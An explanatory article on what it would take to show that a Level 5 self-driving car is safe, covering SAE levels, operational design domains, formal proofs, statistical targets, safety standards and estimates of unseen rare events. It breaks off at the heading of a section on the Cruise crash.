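# Proving that a Level 5 self-driving car is safe: the obstacles and the proposed methods of assurance

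## What Level 5 driving is and what proving it correct would mean

A Level 5 car would drive itself on any road and in any weather that an ordinary human driver can manage, and nobody in the car or working remotely would have to be ready to take over. No such car exists yet. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, describes Level 5 as not available to consumers. The driverless taxis now carrying passengers, including those of the American company Waymo, are Level 4. They drive with no human at the wheel, but only in places and conditions that their operators have chosen.

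Anyone who wants to put a Level 5 car on the road will have to show that it is safe, which people often call "proving it correct". The phrase can mean a theorem, a statistic or an argument, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion. The first step is to define what the car would have to do.

### Who drives, and who copes when something breaks

The numbering comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually cite as J3016. SAE International is an association of engineers that publishes standards for the vehicle industry. J3016's six levels divide the work of driving between a human and a machine. That work includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

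| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Handling a failure | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1 | Human and system, one each | Human | Human | Limited |
| 2 | System | Human | Human | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Human, when alerted | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

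From Level 3 upwards, the hardware and software that do all of the driving while switched on are called an automated driving system (ADS). At Level 3, a person may look away from the road but must respond when the ADS signals for help or when something on the car obviously breaks. A Level 4 car does not need that person, so someone in the driver's seat on a motorway is a passenger and may fall asleep. If the motorway ends and the passenger does not respond to the alert, the ADS stops the car by itself.

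This stop is called the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state to which the system brings the vehicle when it cannot or should not continue the trip. Depending on what has failed and where, the car may pull onto the shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, drive back to its depot, or halt in its lane. A car standing in a live motorway lane at night can be in a minimal risk condition and still be in danger, so anyone arguing that the car is safe has to show that stopping at that spot was acceptable.

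SAE International's levels also exclude the stop a car has to make when it loses both its main and its backup power, or when its computers fail completely. The ADS can then no longer perform any manoeuvre, so some other function of the vehicle has to bring it to a halt where it is. Leaving this stop out is reasonable for a classification, but a safety argument has to cover it, because the people in the car and behind it face the danger whether or not the levels include it.

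Level 4 allows remote human help. A remote assistant may look through the cameras of a stopped car, see that the object ahead is an empty bag, and tell the ADS to proceed, but the ADS still does the driving. If the ADS sometimes relies on a remote person to take over when it fails, it is Level 3, even with nobody in the driver's seat.

### What "not ODD-specific" means

The limits in the last column of the table make up the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, places, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. All the conditions have to hold at once for the system to work as designed.

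Developers can make the operational design domain (ODD) of a Level 4 system as small as they like, so the level alone is a poor measure of how hard the system was to build. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have met the Level 4 definition for decades, but a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is harder to build.

Developers use the ODD mainly to limit what a safety argument must cover. A developer who cannot show that the car is safe in snow can exclude snow, and with it every hazard that snow brings. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, give the example of a system that keeps a car in its lane at up to 100 km/h. That description is too general to verify, so the developer might narrow it to Gothenburg in the daytime, which reduces the hazard analysis, the requirements and the checking. They note that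 finding the right conditions is still difficult, because so many parameters matter and no standard procedure exists for choosing them.

A Level 5 developer gives up that tool almost completely. In a note to the definition, SAE International explains that a Level 5 system must be able to drive throughout its region of the world, wherever a car "can be reasonably operated by a typically skilled human driver". The designers may not restrict it by weather, time of day or geography. But under the same note, the system may pull over and wait in conditions that no driver could manage, such as white-out snow, flooded roads or glare ice. A Level 5 car may also be kept within national borders for legal or commercial reasons, so a car that handled every road in the United States but could not lawfully enter Canada would still qualify.

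Level 5 therefore has a limit, set by what an ordinary human driver can manage. SAE International gives no numbers for "reasonably" or "typically skilled", so a safety case would have to supply them, including how deep the water can be before a typical driver would not reasonably cross it. The system may wait when conditions pass the human limit, but it has to detect this in time. A shallow puddle and a washed-out dip can look much alike to a camera at night. Božović reports that Waymo suspended or restricted some of its service after roads flooded in May 2026. A Level 4 operator can respond to such flooding by excluding heavy rain for a while. A Level 5 car could wait out the flood, but it would still have to drive on all the wet roads that people were using as usual.

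A Level 5 label does not show that the car can do any of this. SAE International states that manufacturers assign levels according to what they intended to build, and that no complete set of tests could confirm a level. A car designed for Level 5 is still Level 5, not Level 4, if it meets a road it cannot handle. The classification also does not measure performance, so a manufacturer could correctly describe a dangerous car as Level 5.

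The April 2021 edition of J3016 is still current. Its international counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is also still in its first edition. Work on the planned successor began in August 2023, according to the German standards institute's entry for it, DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. A safety case written now should name the edition whose definition it uses.

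### Three things people mean by proof

A mathematical proof shows that a model of the system meets a written specification under stated assumptions. Selvaraj and colleagues worked on a case simple enough to follow. Their car must not exceed a critical speed at or beyond a critical position, which covers stopping at a traffic light (the critical speed is then zero) and not running into the vehicle ahead. The statement to prove has the form

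init → [M] guarantee

where M is a model of the car's decisions and motion. In words: if the starting condition holds, then every possible run of the model leads only to states in which the guarantee is true. Tests and simulations sample some of the runs. The proof covers all of them, including those that nobody would have thought to try.

A safety proof applies only where its assumptions hold. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, ignoring any delay before braking starts. At 100 km/h, with brakes and tyres that deliver 8 metres per second squared, that distance is about 48 metres. If a theorem guarantees a stop on that basis and the car meets packed snow that allows only 2 metres per second squared, the car will need about 193 metres. The theorem is still true, but its braking assumption is false on this road. A Level 4 developer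 can keep the assumption true by excluding snow, but a Level 5 developer has to justify a braking figure for every surface that people drive on, or prove something about how the car estimates its grip.

The proof by Selvaraj and colleagues also assumes that the car's sensing is accurate. In the design they verify, a safety controller checks each requested acceleration and passes it on only if it is safe. The controller receives the car's own state and the critical position from other parts of the system. If those parts miss a pedestrian, the controller will check the acceleration as if the pedestrian were not there.

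A statistical demonstration counts outcomes, such as deaths, without examining how the car works. It gives an upper bound on a failure rate, such as the number of deaths per hundred million miles, with a confidence level attached. Confidence of 95% means that a system worse than the bound would have produced results this good at most 5% of the time. The evidence includes failures from causes that no one has modelled, which no theorem can cover. It is slow to collect for rare events. Showing that a car kills no more often than American drivers do would take about 275 million miles without a death. The results also come from particular roads and a particular version of the software, so it is debatable whether they still apply after an update or a move to a new city.

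A safety case is a written, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can draw on both theorems and statistics. A theorem might establish that the car always brakes in time for a pedestrian it has detected, and test data might bound how often it fails to detect one. The case then has to give reasons for thinking that the test conditions resemble those on the streets where the car will drive. A reviewer can accept the theorem and the data and still reject those reasons, so a safety case is closer to proof in the legal sense than in the mathematical sense. It is hard to see how else to show that a whole Level 5 car is safe, because theorems apply to models of its parts and mileage data to driving already done.

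### Meeting the specification and being safe

Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking that the specification is the right one, so that a system that met it would be safe in actual use. A mathematical proof is the strictest form of verification, but it cannot show that the specification is the right one.

A car can meet its specification and still be unsafe. Suppose the specification requires the car to stop before a marked crossing whenever a pedestrian is on it. The car does so in ten thousand tests, or engineers prove that it always will. If a boy then runs out between two parked vans forty metres short of the crossing, the car could hit him without violating the specification, because the rule covers only pedestrians on the crossing.

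The engineers now widen the rule so that the car stops for anyone who is on the road or about to step onto it. They then have to define "about to step". A woman at the kerb looking at her phone may be about to cross or may be waiting for a bus. If the car has a low threshold for deciding that someone will step out, it brakes hard at every bus stop, with traffic close behind it, but with a high threshold it reacts too late to the boy. Even a perfect stop can do harm on a road with two lanes in each direction, where the halted car may hide the pedestrian from a driver coming past in the next lane. In each case the program correctly follows the specification, but the specification is wrong or incomplete. Standards for finding hazards are meant to catch such gaps early, but they cannot guarantee that every hazard has been found.

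Selvaraj and colleagues start from the safety goal that the car should always keep a safe distance from objects in front of it to avoid collisions. They note that this is hard to verify for every situation the car might meet, so they prove it under specific assumptions. The goal covers only objects in front of the car, and a car that never moved would satisfy it.

### The central difficulty

Dangerous failures are rare, so a car can drive for years without revealing one, and a clean record is weak evidence about the failures that matter most. The environment has no boundary, so no list of situations to test or specify is ever complete. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes driverless cars in 15 US cities that keep running into new situations they have no script to handle, even though the company chose those cities. A Level 4 developer can reduce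 the problem by driving in fewer places, an option a Level 5 developer doesn't have. The parts of the system that label camera images as "pedestrian" or "empty bag" learn from examples, because nobody knows how to write a full specification of what a pedestrian looks like. Without one, there is no complete standard to verify those parts against.

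## Deciding how safe is safe enough

Every moving car carries some risk, so anyone who approves a Level 5 car has to decide how much risk to accept. Engineers define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) notes that in everyday speech "safe" often means that nothing bad will happen. It warns that a regulator who writes rules with that meaning in mind could keep automated cars off the road altogether, since a car cautious enough to rule out all harm would be little use for transport.

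An acceptance criterion replaces the word "safe" with a threshold that can be checked against evidence. To turn "safer than a human" into a criterion, the developer must specify the harm (deaths, serious injuries or all crashes), the unit of exposure (miles or hours), the human drivers and roads used for comparison, and the margin by which the car must be safer. Waymo (2025) acknowledged that companies have not agreed on how to build the case that a car is ready.

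### From a hazard to a threshold

ISO 21448 is the vehicle industry's standard for dangers that arise when no part has broken, for instance when the software misreads a scene. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, follow its steps for automatic emergency braking. The dangerous behaviour is braking for no reason, because the car behind may then run into the back. The benchmark is how often human drivers have rear-end collisions. If M is the distance that all vehicles drive in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions in that year, the average distance between collisions is

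B = M / A

For example, if there were 500 collisions in a billion miles (invented figures), B would be 2 million miles. The acceptance criterion would then be at most one needless braking per 2 million miles, or per 4 million if the developer adds a safety factor of 2. The developer then turns the criterion into a validation target, such as a number of test miles and the number of needless brakings allowed in them.

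Even this simple case involves judgement. Most needless braking would not end in a collision, so counting each instance as a collision makes the criterion stricter than necessary. But the collision statistics include cases where the driver in front braked for a good reason, and the standard's example corrects for these with an estimated factor. A Level 5 developer would repeat the exercise for every dangerous behaviour on the list.

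### The candidate criteria

ISO 21448 lets the developer choose the benchmark. The most popular choice is positive risk balance, the requirement that the car cause fewer casualties overall than the human driving it replaces. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made this a condition for licensing in 2017. The benchmark comes from road statistics, and the criterion counts the harm that people care about most. It does not specify how large the improvement must be or who must benefit.

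Aviation regulators set an absolute limit on failures, such as less than one in a given number of hours. A limit like this for self-driving cars would not loosen if human drivers got worse, but someone would have to justify the number. One method listed in ISO 21448, minimum endogenous mortality, starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die and allows a new technology to increase that rate by only a small fraction.

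British safety regulators ask for risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. A developer must keep making the system safer until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth. Under this rule, a developer whose car is already safer than human drivers would still have to fit a cheap heater that stops its cameras icing over. Developers cannot prove compliance with test miles alone, because a reviewer has to examine which improvements they rejected and why.

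According to UN News (2026), the United Nations rules of June 2026 require an ADS to match or exceed a competent human driver, and its manufacturer to show that it poses no unreasonable risk. R157, an older UN regulation for Level 3 systems, sets a similar benchmark. Nolte and colleagues quote its definition of unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Matching a competent and careful driver is a stricter test than matching the average, because the national death rate includes drivers who were drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. It is also harder to measure, because no one records how carefully people drive on the miles without a crash, so the crash rate of careful drivers is unknown.

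R157 deals with this by providing two mathematical models of a careful driver. An assessor runs the ADS and a model through the same simulated events, such as a vehicle ahead braking unexpectedly, and compares the results. Because the models are the standard, a system that reacts late will pass if the model reacts equally late. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) examined how competent and careful the two models are.

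The 2026 rules leave the method to the manufacturer. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the negotiations, has published draft amendments to the guidance. In UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the United Kingdom proposed in May that manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the careful-driver test. They could compare the car with a reference driver, or specify the behaviour expected of a careful driver and check the car against that. Under a fuller UNECE draft, they may also combine approaches, and no single approach is presumed better. The guidance is not final, but the timetable in *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) allows for adoption in March 2027.

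Two manufacturers could therefore satisfy the same clause with quite different tests, and a reviewer would have to judge each test before looking at its results. The negotiators intended this flexibility. Japan's representative told them in March that the rules depend less on strict pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring, according to the session report attached to UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

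The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade association in the US, supported the UN text overall but told the US regulator that the careful-driver test "lacks objective measurement criteria". It would prefer performance measures for specific scenarios. The objection is fair, because no car can fail the test until someone defines it in numbers. But scenario tests need pass marks too, and the obvious way to set them is to ask what a good driver would have done.

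Waymo has built a computer model of such a driver. The model, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), represents a driver who is sober and already looking at the danger when it appears. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) concedes that no real person drives this well all the time, since everyone sometimes looks away from the road. It also cites a study that put the model into reconstructions of real fatal collisions, as the driver responding to someone else's surprising move. The model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk in that role.

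To pass, Waymo's system has to do at least as well as NIEON across groups of similar scenarios. The researchers consider it impractical to require this in every scenario, partly because NIEON has an unfair advantage. They simulate it braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keep the best result, while a real driver has to choose one. The test covers only conflicts that other road users start, so a car that causes crashes itself could still pass. It also leaves out sensor failures. The researchers do not weight the scenarios by how often they occur, so the results cannot be converted into a crash rate.

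Waymo uses this test as one of twelve criteria for releasing new software. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the others, which include predicted collision rates against a human benchmark, compliance with traffic rules, and behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists. Another covers improper stops and strandings, so a car cannot pass by staying still. The paper gives no numerical targets, so outsiders can see what Waymo measures but not which results would block a release.

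### One target worked through in numbers

The current death rate from human driving is a natural starting point for setting a safety target. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles (*Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*). NHTSA's figure for the first half of 2026 is 1.02 (*Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*), but the full-year figure is the better benchmark because the rate tends to rise later in the year. In 2014, for example, it rose from 0.99 in the first quarter to 1.17 in the last (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*).

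Engineers often state failure rates per hour, so the figure needs converting. A car averaging 30 mph covers 30 miles in an hour:

(1.10 / 100,000,000) deaths per mile × 30 miles per hour = 3.3 / 10,000,000 deaths per hour

That is one death in about 3 million hours. Someone who drove for an hour every day would take about 8,300 years to drive that many hours. The hourly rate depends on the assumed speed and would be twice as high at 60 mph.

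Aviation's well-known limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately. Certification guidance for large aircraft assumes about a hundred such kinds, which gives a total of one in 10 million per hour. That total is about a third of the human driving rate, so it is misleading to compare human driving only with the limit for a single kind of failure, which is 330 times lower. A catastrophic failure in an airliner can also kill hundreds of people. A developer that promises "aviation-grade" safety should say which of the two aviation figures it means, because they differ by a factor of a hundred.

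Suppose the developer of a Level 5 car adopts one death in 10 million hours as the target for the whole car, about 30% of the human rate. The engineers then need to know how much of it each part of the system may use up. An invented but plausible division looks like this:

| Part of the system | Deaths allowed per 100 million hours | Miles per death at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (detecting and identifying what is around the car) | 5 | 600 million |
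| Planning (deciding how to drive) | 3 | 1 billion |
| Hardware (computers, brakes, steering, power) | 1 | 3 billion |
| Reserve for causes nobody has listed | 1 | 3 billion |
| Whole car | 10 | 300 million |

The perception team cannot wait for deaths, so it needs a limit on a more frequent event. If one in 100 dangerous missed detections leads to a death, the team may allow one such miss every 200,000 hours, or 6 million miles. This is much easier to test than a limit of one death every 600 million miles, but it relies on the assumption that 99 in 100 misses end without a death. If only 90 in 100 do, the limit tightens to one miss every 60 million miles.

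Adding up the shares gives a valid upper limit as long as every death belongs to at least one row, but some deaths might not. For example, the perception system may report a cyclist slightly late and the planning system may choose a slightly high speed, both within their specifications. The car could then hit the cyclist without either team recording a failure.

A developer can overestimate the benefit of backup sensors. If a camera and a laser sensor each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million. But wet snow can cover both sensors at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, one event that disables several supposedly separate safeguards. Favarò and colleagues think it is not yet possible to calculate the total risk from all sources. A table like the one above still helps to set each team's requirements,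 but the developer needs separate evidence about the whole car.

### The argument over early deployment

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy research organisation, estimated how many lives could be lost by setting the threshold too high. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 possible futures they modelled. In one, automated cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, improve to 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators don't allow them until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and they save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all 500 futures, and in the short term in most of them.

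The argument for deploying early depends on cars improving because they drive more, and on the public tolerating the deaths that happen meanwhile. Kalra warned that a backlash against a single crash could halt the industry and cause more deaths than any delay in deployment would. She thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect.

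It is also hard to tell when a car has become 10% safer than human drivers, and Kalra and Groves acknowledged that there was no accepted method for doing so. Even the human benchmark is uncertain by about 10%. NHTSA's rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02, but *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the non-profit National Safety Council (NSC), gives 1.12. The NSC also counts deaths off public roads and deaths up to a year after the crash. A company aiming for a 10% improvement could easily release a car that was no safer than human drivers.

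Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, and others raise the more basic objection that a good average safety record can hide new kinds of harm, risk shifted onto pedestrians, and negligent driving. Nolte and colleagues report that Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen want a definition of safety that goes beyond net harm.

An automated fleet could reduce total road deaths while killing more pedestrians and cyclists. Suppose human drivers would kill 1,100 people over 100 billion miles, 900 in vehicles and 200 on foot or on bicycles, while an automated fleet would kill 500 people in vehicles and 300 outside them. Total deaths would fall by 27%, but deaths among people outside vehicles would rise by half. Those people gain nothing from the passengers' extra safety, and they did not choose to take part. A similar divergence can occur with human drivers.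 American road deaths came close to a record low in 2025 while cyclist deaths reached a 40-year high, according to Carscoops' *US Road Deaths Are Nearing A Record Low* (2026).

Negligence is a separate issue from who gets hurt. A car that ran one in every thousand red lights might seldom hit anyone and could still have a better crash record than human drivers. But years of safe driving do not excuse a human driver who runs a red light and kills someone, and Koopman sees no reason they should excuse a manufacturer.

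Defenders of the average can reasonably reply that, in the invented example, keeping the automated fleet off the road would lead to 300 more deaths, and those victims matter as much as the cyclists. Nolte and colleagues share some of Koopman and Widen's concerns but doubt that a new definition is necessary. They argue that existing definitions of risk already allow developers to count more than physical and financial harm.

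A rule can also be too strict. The UN text included a requirement that the car's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that no driving system could meet it, because sensors can be blocked, people are unpredictable and cars can't stop instantly.

Requiring a car to pass both on average and in each important group resolves much of the dispute. Favarò and colleagues call overall statistics versus behaviour in single events a false choice, and want both. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) likewise proposes both "global" and "scenario-based" criteria. In the invented example, the fleet would pass overall but fail for people outside vehicles, and the developer would have to fix that before release.

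This solution requires separate evidence for each group, and a safe car can fail by chance. If a car is safe enough in all of 20 groups, but each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong failure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Regulators would have to allow for this when they set the thresholds, or they would bring back the delays that RAND warned about. These drawbacks still seem worth accepting for the groups where a failure would kill people who did not choose the risk.

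### What Level 5 adds

Waymo reduces the conflict between speed and caution by starting in a limited area and adding harder conditions as evidence grows. A company that releases a car to drive everywhere from the first day cannot do this, and it also has less guidance to follow. ISO 21448 covers systems up to Level 5, but the newer document on designing and testing automated driving systems, BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, covers only Levels 3 and 4.

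The human benchmark is also weakest for difficult driving conditions, where it is most needed to judge a Level 5 car. A death rate requires a count of deaths and a count of miles. Police reports usually note whether a fatal crash happened at night or in snow, but nobody measures how many miles people drive on snow-covered rural roads after dark. Separate benchmarks for each state are of limited help because the numbers become small and unstable. In the first half of 2026, according to NSC, deaths rose 18% in Vermont and fell 30% in Hawaii.

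A national average can hide a car that is dangerous in snow. Suppose that 2% of miles are on snow or ice, and that the car's death rate per 100 million miles is 10 there and 0.5 everywhere else. Its average is

0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.69

which is 37% below the human rate of 1.10. If human drivers have a rate of 2 in snow, the car is five times as dangerous as they are in those conditions and still passes comfortably. In a northern state where 10% of miles are on snow, its average rises to 1.45, while that of human drivers rises only to about 1.17. The same car would then pass or fail depending on where people bought it. A Level 5 developer, who may not exclude snow, needs a separate limit for it.

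It is not obvious what that limit should be. SAE International's definition of Level 5 requires the car to drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could, while the UN rules require it to drive as well as a careful person. Many typical drivers set out on icy nights when a careful one might stay at home. A Level 5 car would have to make the journey and meet a standard that few human drivers have set on that road. The developer could not get this standard from crash statistics and would have to build it from studies of how attentive people brake, steer and choose their speed on ice. A model such as NIEON could be the starting point, but only after researchers had fitted it to driving in those conditions.

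## Listing what the vehicle must handle when no road is excluded

The developer of a Level 5 car cannot exclude conditions such as snow, fog, roadworks, loose cattle or a junction where a police officer is overruling the traffic lights. For each of the many conditions like these, the developer has to specify what the car should do, which is already difficult, then show that doing it would be safe and that the car does it.

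### From a description of the road to a requirement

Safety engineers have a procedure for building such a list, and *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out a version for autonomous systems of all kinds. The engineers describe the environment, identify the scenarios that can arise in it, and pick out those where a decision by the system could lead to harm. They then write requirements to prevent the harm, look for what they have missed, and repeat the process.

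At some roadworks, a worker holds a board with "stop" on one side and "slow" on the other. The description has to include the worker, the board, the cones and the lighting. In one hazardous scenario, the car arrives with a low sun behind the worker and decides to go while traffic is coming the other way. The car might then be required to stop before the closed lane unless it has recognised a signal to proceed. One reviewer will ask what happens if the worker has put the board down and is waving. Another will point out that the requirement itself is faulty, because the car would wait all night for a signal if the crew went home and left the cones behind.

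It is hard to decide how finely to describe the world. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an indoor robot whose engineers list "walls" but not what they are made of, and so miss glass walls, which a laser sensor may not detect. They would also list children separately from adults for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area. But each distinction multiplies the number of combinations. Ten road features with five possible values each give about 9.8 million combinations, and with ten values each they give 10 billion.

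Hawkins and colleagues say that no one can list every scenario for an urban street. They recommend having experienced people review the list, simulating the scenarios so that reviewers understand them, and comparing the list with what vehicles encounter in the field. Their safety argument has one branch for driving within the car's defined operating conditions and another for straying outside them. A Level 4 safety case can rely heavily on the second branch, since the car may stop when it leaves those conditions. A Level 5 car's operating conditions exclude almost nothing, so the first branch has to cover even the situations that nobody thought of.

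### When a part breaks

ISO 26262, the vehicle industry's safety standard, covers harm from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a steering motor that cuts out. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters) and controllability (how easily the driver could avoid the harm). *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the three ratings are added together. An event that totals 7 gets the lowest safety level, A, and each further point raises the level by one, up to D at 10. An event that totals 6 or less gets no safety level.

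Suppose a car loses drive power on a motorway. A crash there could kill, so severity is 3, and motorway driving is common, so exposure is 4. If most drivers could coast to the shoulder, controllability is 1. The total is 8, which means level B. Without a driver, controllability rises to 3, its worst value, so the total rises to 10 and the fault needs level D, which is two levels more rigorous.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard defines controllability by "the timely reactions of the driver", so the rating cannot apply directly at Levels 4 and 5. A developer could be cautious and give every fault the worst rating, but then a car with an excellent backup system would be rated the same as one with none. The paper proposes instead to rate the car's ability to hand over to its own backup and reach a minimal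 risk condition before the fault becomes dangerous. Anyone claiming a good rating would have to state the fault, the driving conditions, the deadline and the number of trials.

Shinde and colleagues also distinguish the backup the engineers designed from the one the car can achieve on a given road. A car may have a reliable system for pulling onto the shoulder but break down where the shoulder is full of parked lorries. Under their scheme, a developer whose tests show such a gap would weaken the claim, test further, change the design or restrict the operational design domain (ODD). A Level 5 developer can't restrict the ODD, and a weaker claim may no longer support Level 5. The scheme is a proposal, and its pass marks still need calibrating.

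### When nothing breaks

ISO 21448 covers harm from a car with no broken part, under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) explains that ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and covers only departures from that functionality. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes the two weaknesses that engineers are asked to look for under ISO 21448. One is an insufficient specification, as with the car at the abandoned roadworks. The other is insufficient performance, as with a car that cannot read the board against the sun, even if its specification is perfect.

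The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list as follows (the examples are added here):

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a van parked on a clear street | Area 2: a board the camera cannot read against a low sun |
| Unknown | Area 4: an odd event that the car would happen to handle well | Area 3: an odd event that the car would handle badly |

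Engineers try to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. When they know about a scenario, they can change the car and test the change. They first have to find the unknown ones through driving, simulation or more careful analysis.

ISO's measures for dealing with a known hazard include modifying the system, restricting what it does and handing authority to someone else. Level 5 rules out most restrictions and, because there is no driver to take over, most handovers. The developer therefore has to improve the car until it can deal with the hazard.

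Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for finding hazards that can arise even when no part is broken. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and diagram who or what controls the vehicle and what information each controller receives. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it should not, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. If harm could follow, they work out what might cause the error, which is often that the controller's model of the world is wrong.

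Asking these questions about the command "pull over to the side" reveals some obvious dangers, such as a cyclist on the inside. It may also reveal a less obvious one, which is that the car could pull over while somebody is underneath it. An analysis that starts from component failures could easily miss this, because the motor, brakes and steering would all be working. STPA prompts analysts to ask when a command would be harmful, but they still have to think of the circumstances themselves, and a completed table doesn't show that they thought of them all.

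### Why the list keeps growing

Edwin Olson, who runs the driverless vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. Events like this are a difficulty because there may be an enormous number of them, even though each is too rare to matter much by itself.

Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary worlds to show why the number of kinds of surprise matters. In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and the developer tests it for a billion miles and fixes every problem found. In the first world there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. Testing reveals each kind about ten times, and with luck the developer fixes them all. In the second there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Testing reveals only about 1% of them, so after all the repairs the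 car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

In the second pattern, which statisticians call a heavy tail, very rare kinds of event together make up a large share of the total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that test driving and fixing each failure may not be enough if events follow this pattern. Koopman put a question mark after his claim that the real world has a heavy tail, and the two worlds are extremes. A developer can, however, use test records to estimate how much remains unseen.

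The method goes back to Alan Turing and Irving Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The Good–Turing estimate, in the form that *NOVA* (2026) gives, is

probability that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / N

where N is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If many kinds have turned up only once, there are probably many more that have not turned up yet.

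Suppose a developer logs 10 million test miles, treats each mile as one observation, and finds 50 kinds of situation that occurred exactly once (an invented figure). The estimated chance of meeting an unlisted kind in any given mile is 50 / 10,000,000, or one encounter every 200,000 miles. Someone driving 12,000 miles a year would have one about every 17 years. A million such cars would cover 12 billion miles a year and have about 60,000 encounters. This total includes repeat encounters with the same kind of situation by different cars.

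Most of these encounters would be harmless, but the fleet can meet a strict safety target only if very few are fatal. The whole-car risk budget worked out earlier allowed one death per 3 billion miles from causes that nobody had listed. For this fleet, that is four deaths a year, so no more than one encounter in 15,000 could be fatal. A test log containing 50 one-off situations is too small to show that the car meets that limit.

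The formula would give different estimates for Koopman's two worlds. With 100 kinds, each seen about ten times, almost none would have appeared exactly once, so the estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 would have appeared once in the billion miles, so the formula would correctly estimate one new kind every 1.01 million miles. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the same approach to software testing, to estimate the risk that remains when a long test has found no fault.

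The estimate assumes that observations are independent and come from a source that stays the same, which is less true of roads. One hailstorm can produce forty strange miles in a row, and ten million miles in Arizona reveal little about Norway. A Level 4 operator can come closer to meeting the assumption by testing on the streets where its taxis will run, but a Level 5 developer would need to sample everywhere its customers might go. The general error bound in *NOVA* is also weak here, because it shrinks roughly as one over the square root of N. For 10 million miles it is about one in 3,200, some 60 times larger than the estimate itself. The estimate may be far more accurate than this bound implies, since a count of 50 would typically vary by only about 7 between repeated tests.

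How the developer defines "kinds" can affect the estimate more than any of this. If the disco ball is classified as "pedestrian carrying something", it is not new. Broad labels might reduce the 50 one-off kinds to 5, and the fleet's yearly encounters with new kinds to 6,000. Narrow labels that distinguish coats by colour might raise those figures to 5,000 and 6 million. A sensible rule is to separate two situations when the car should respond differently to them or its sensors might, but the developer must then know in advance which differences matter. A developer could also make the estimate look better by merging categories, so a reviewer should ask who defined them and whether they did so before seeing the data.

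### The Cruise crash

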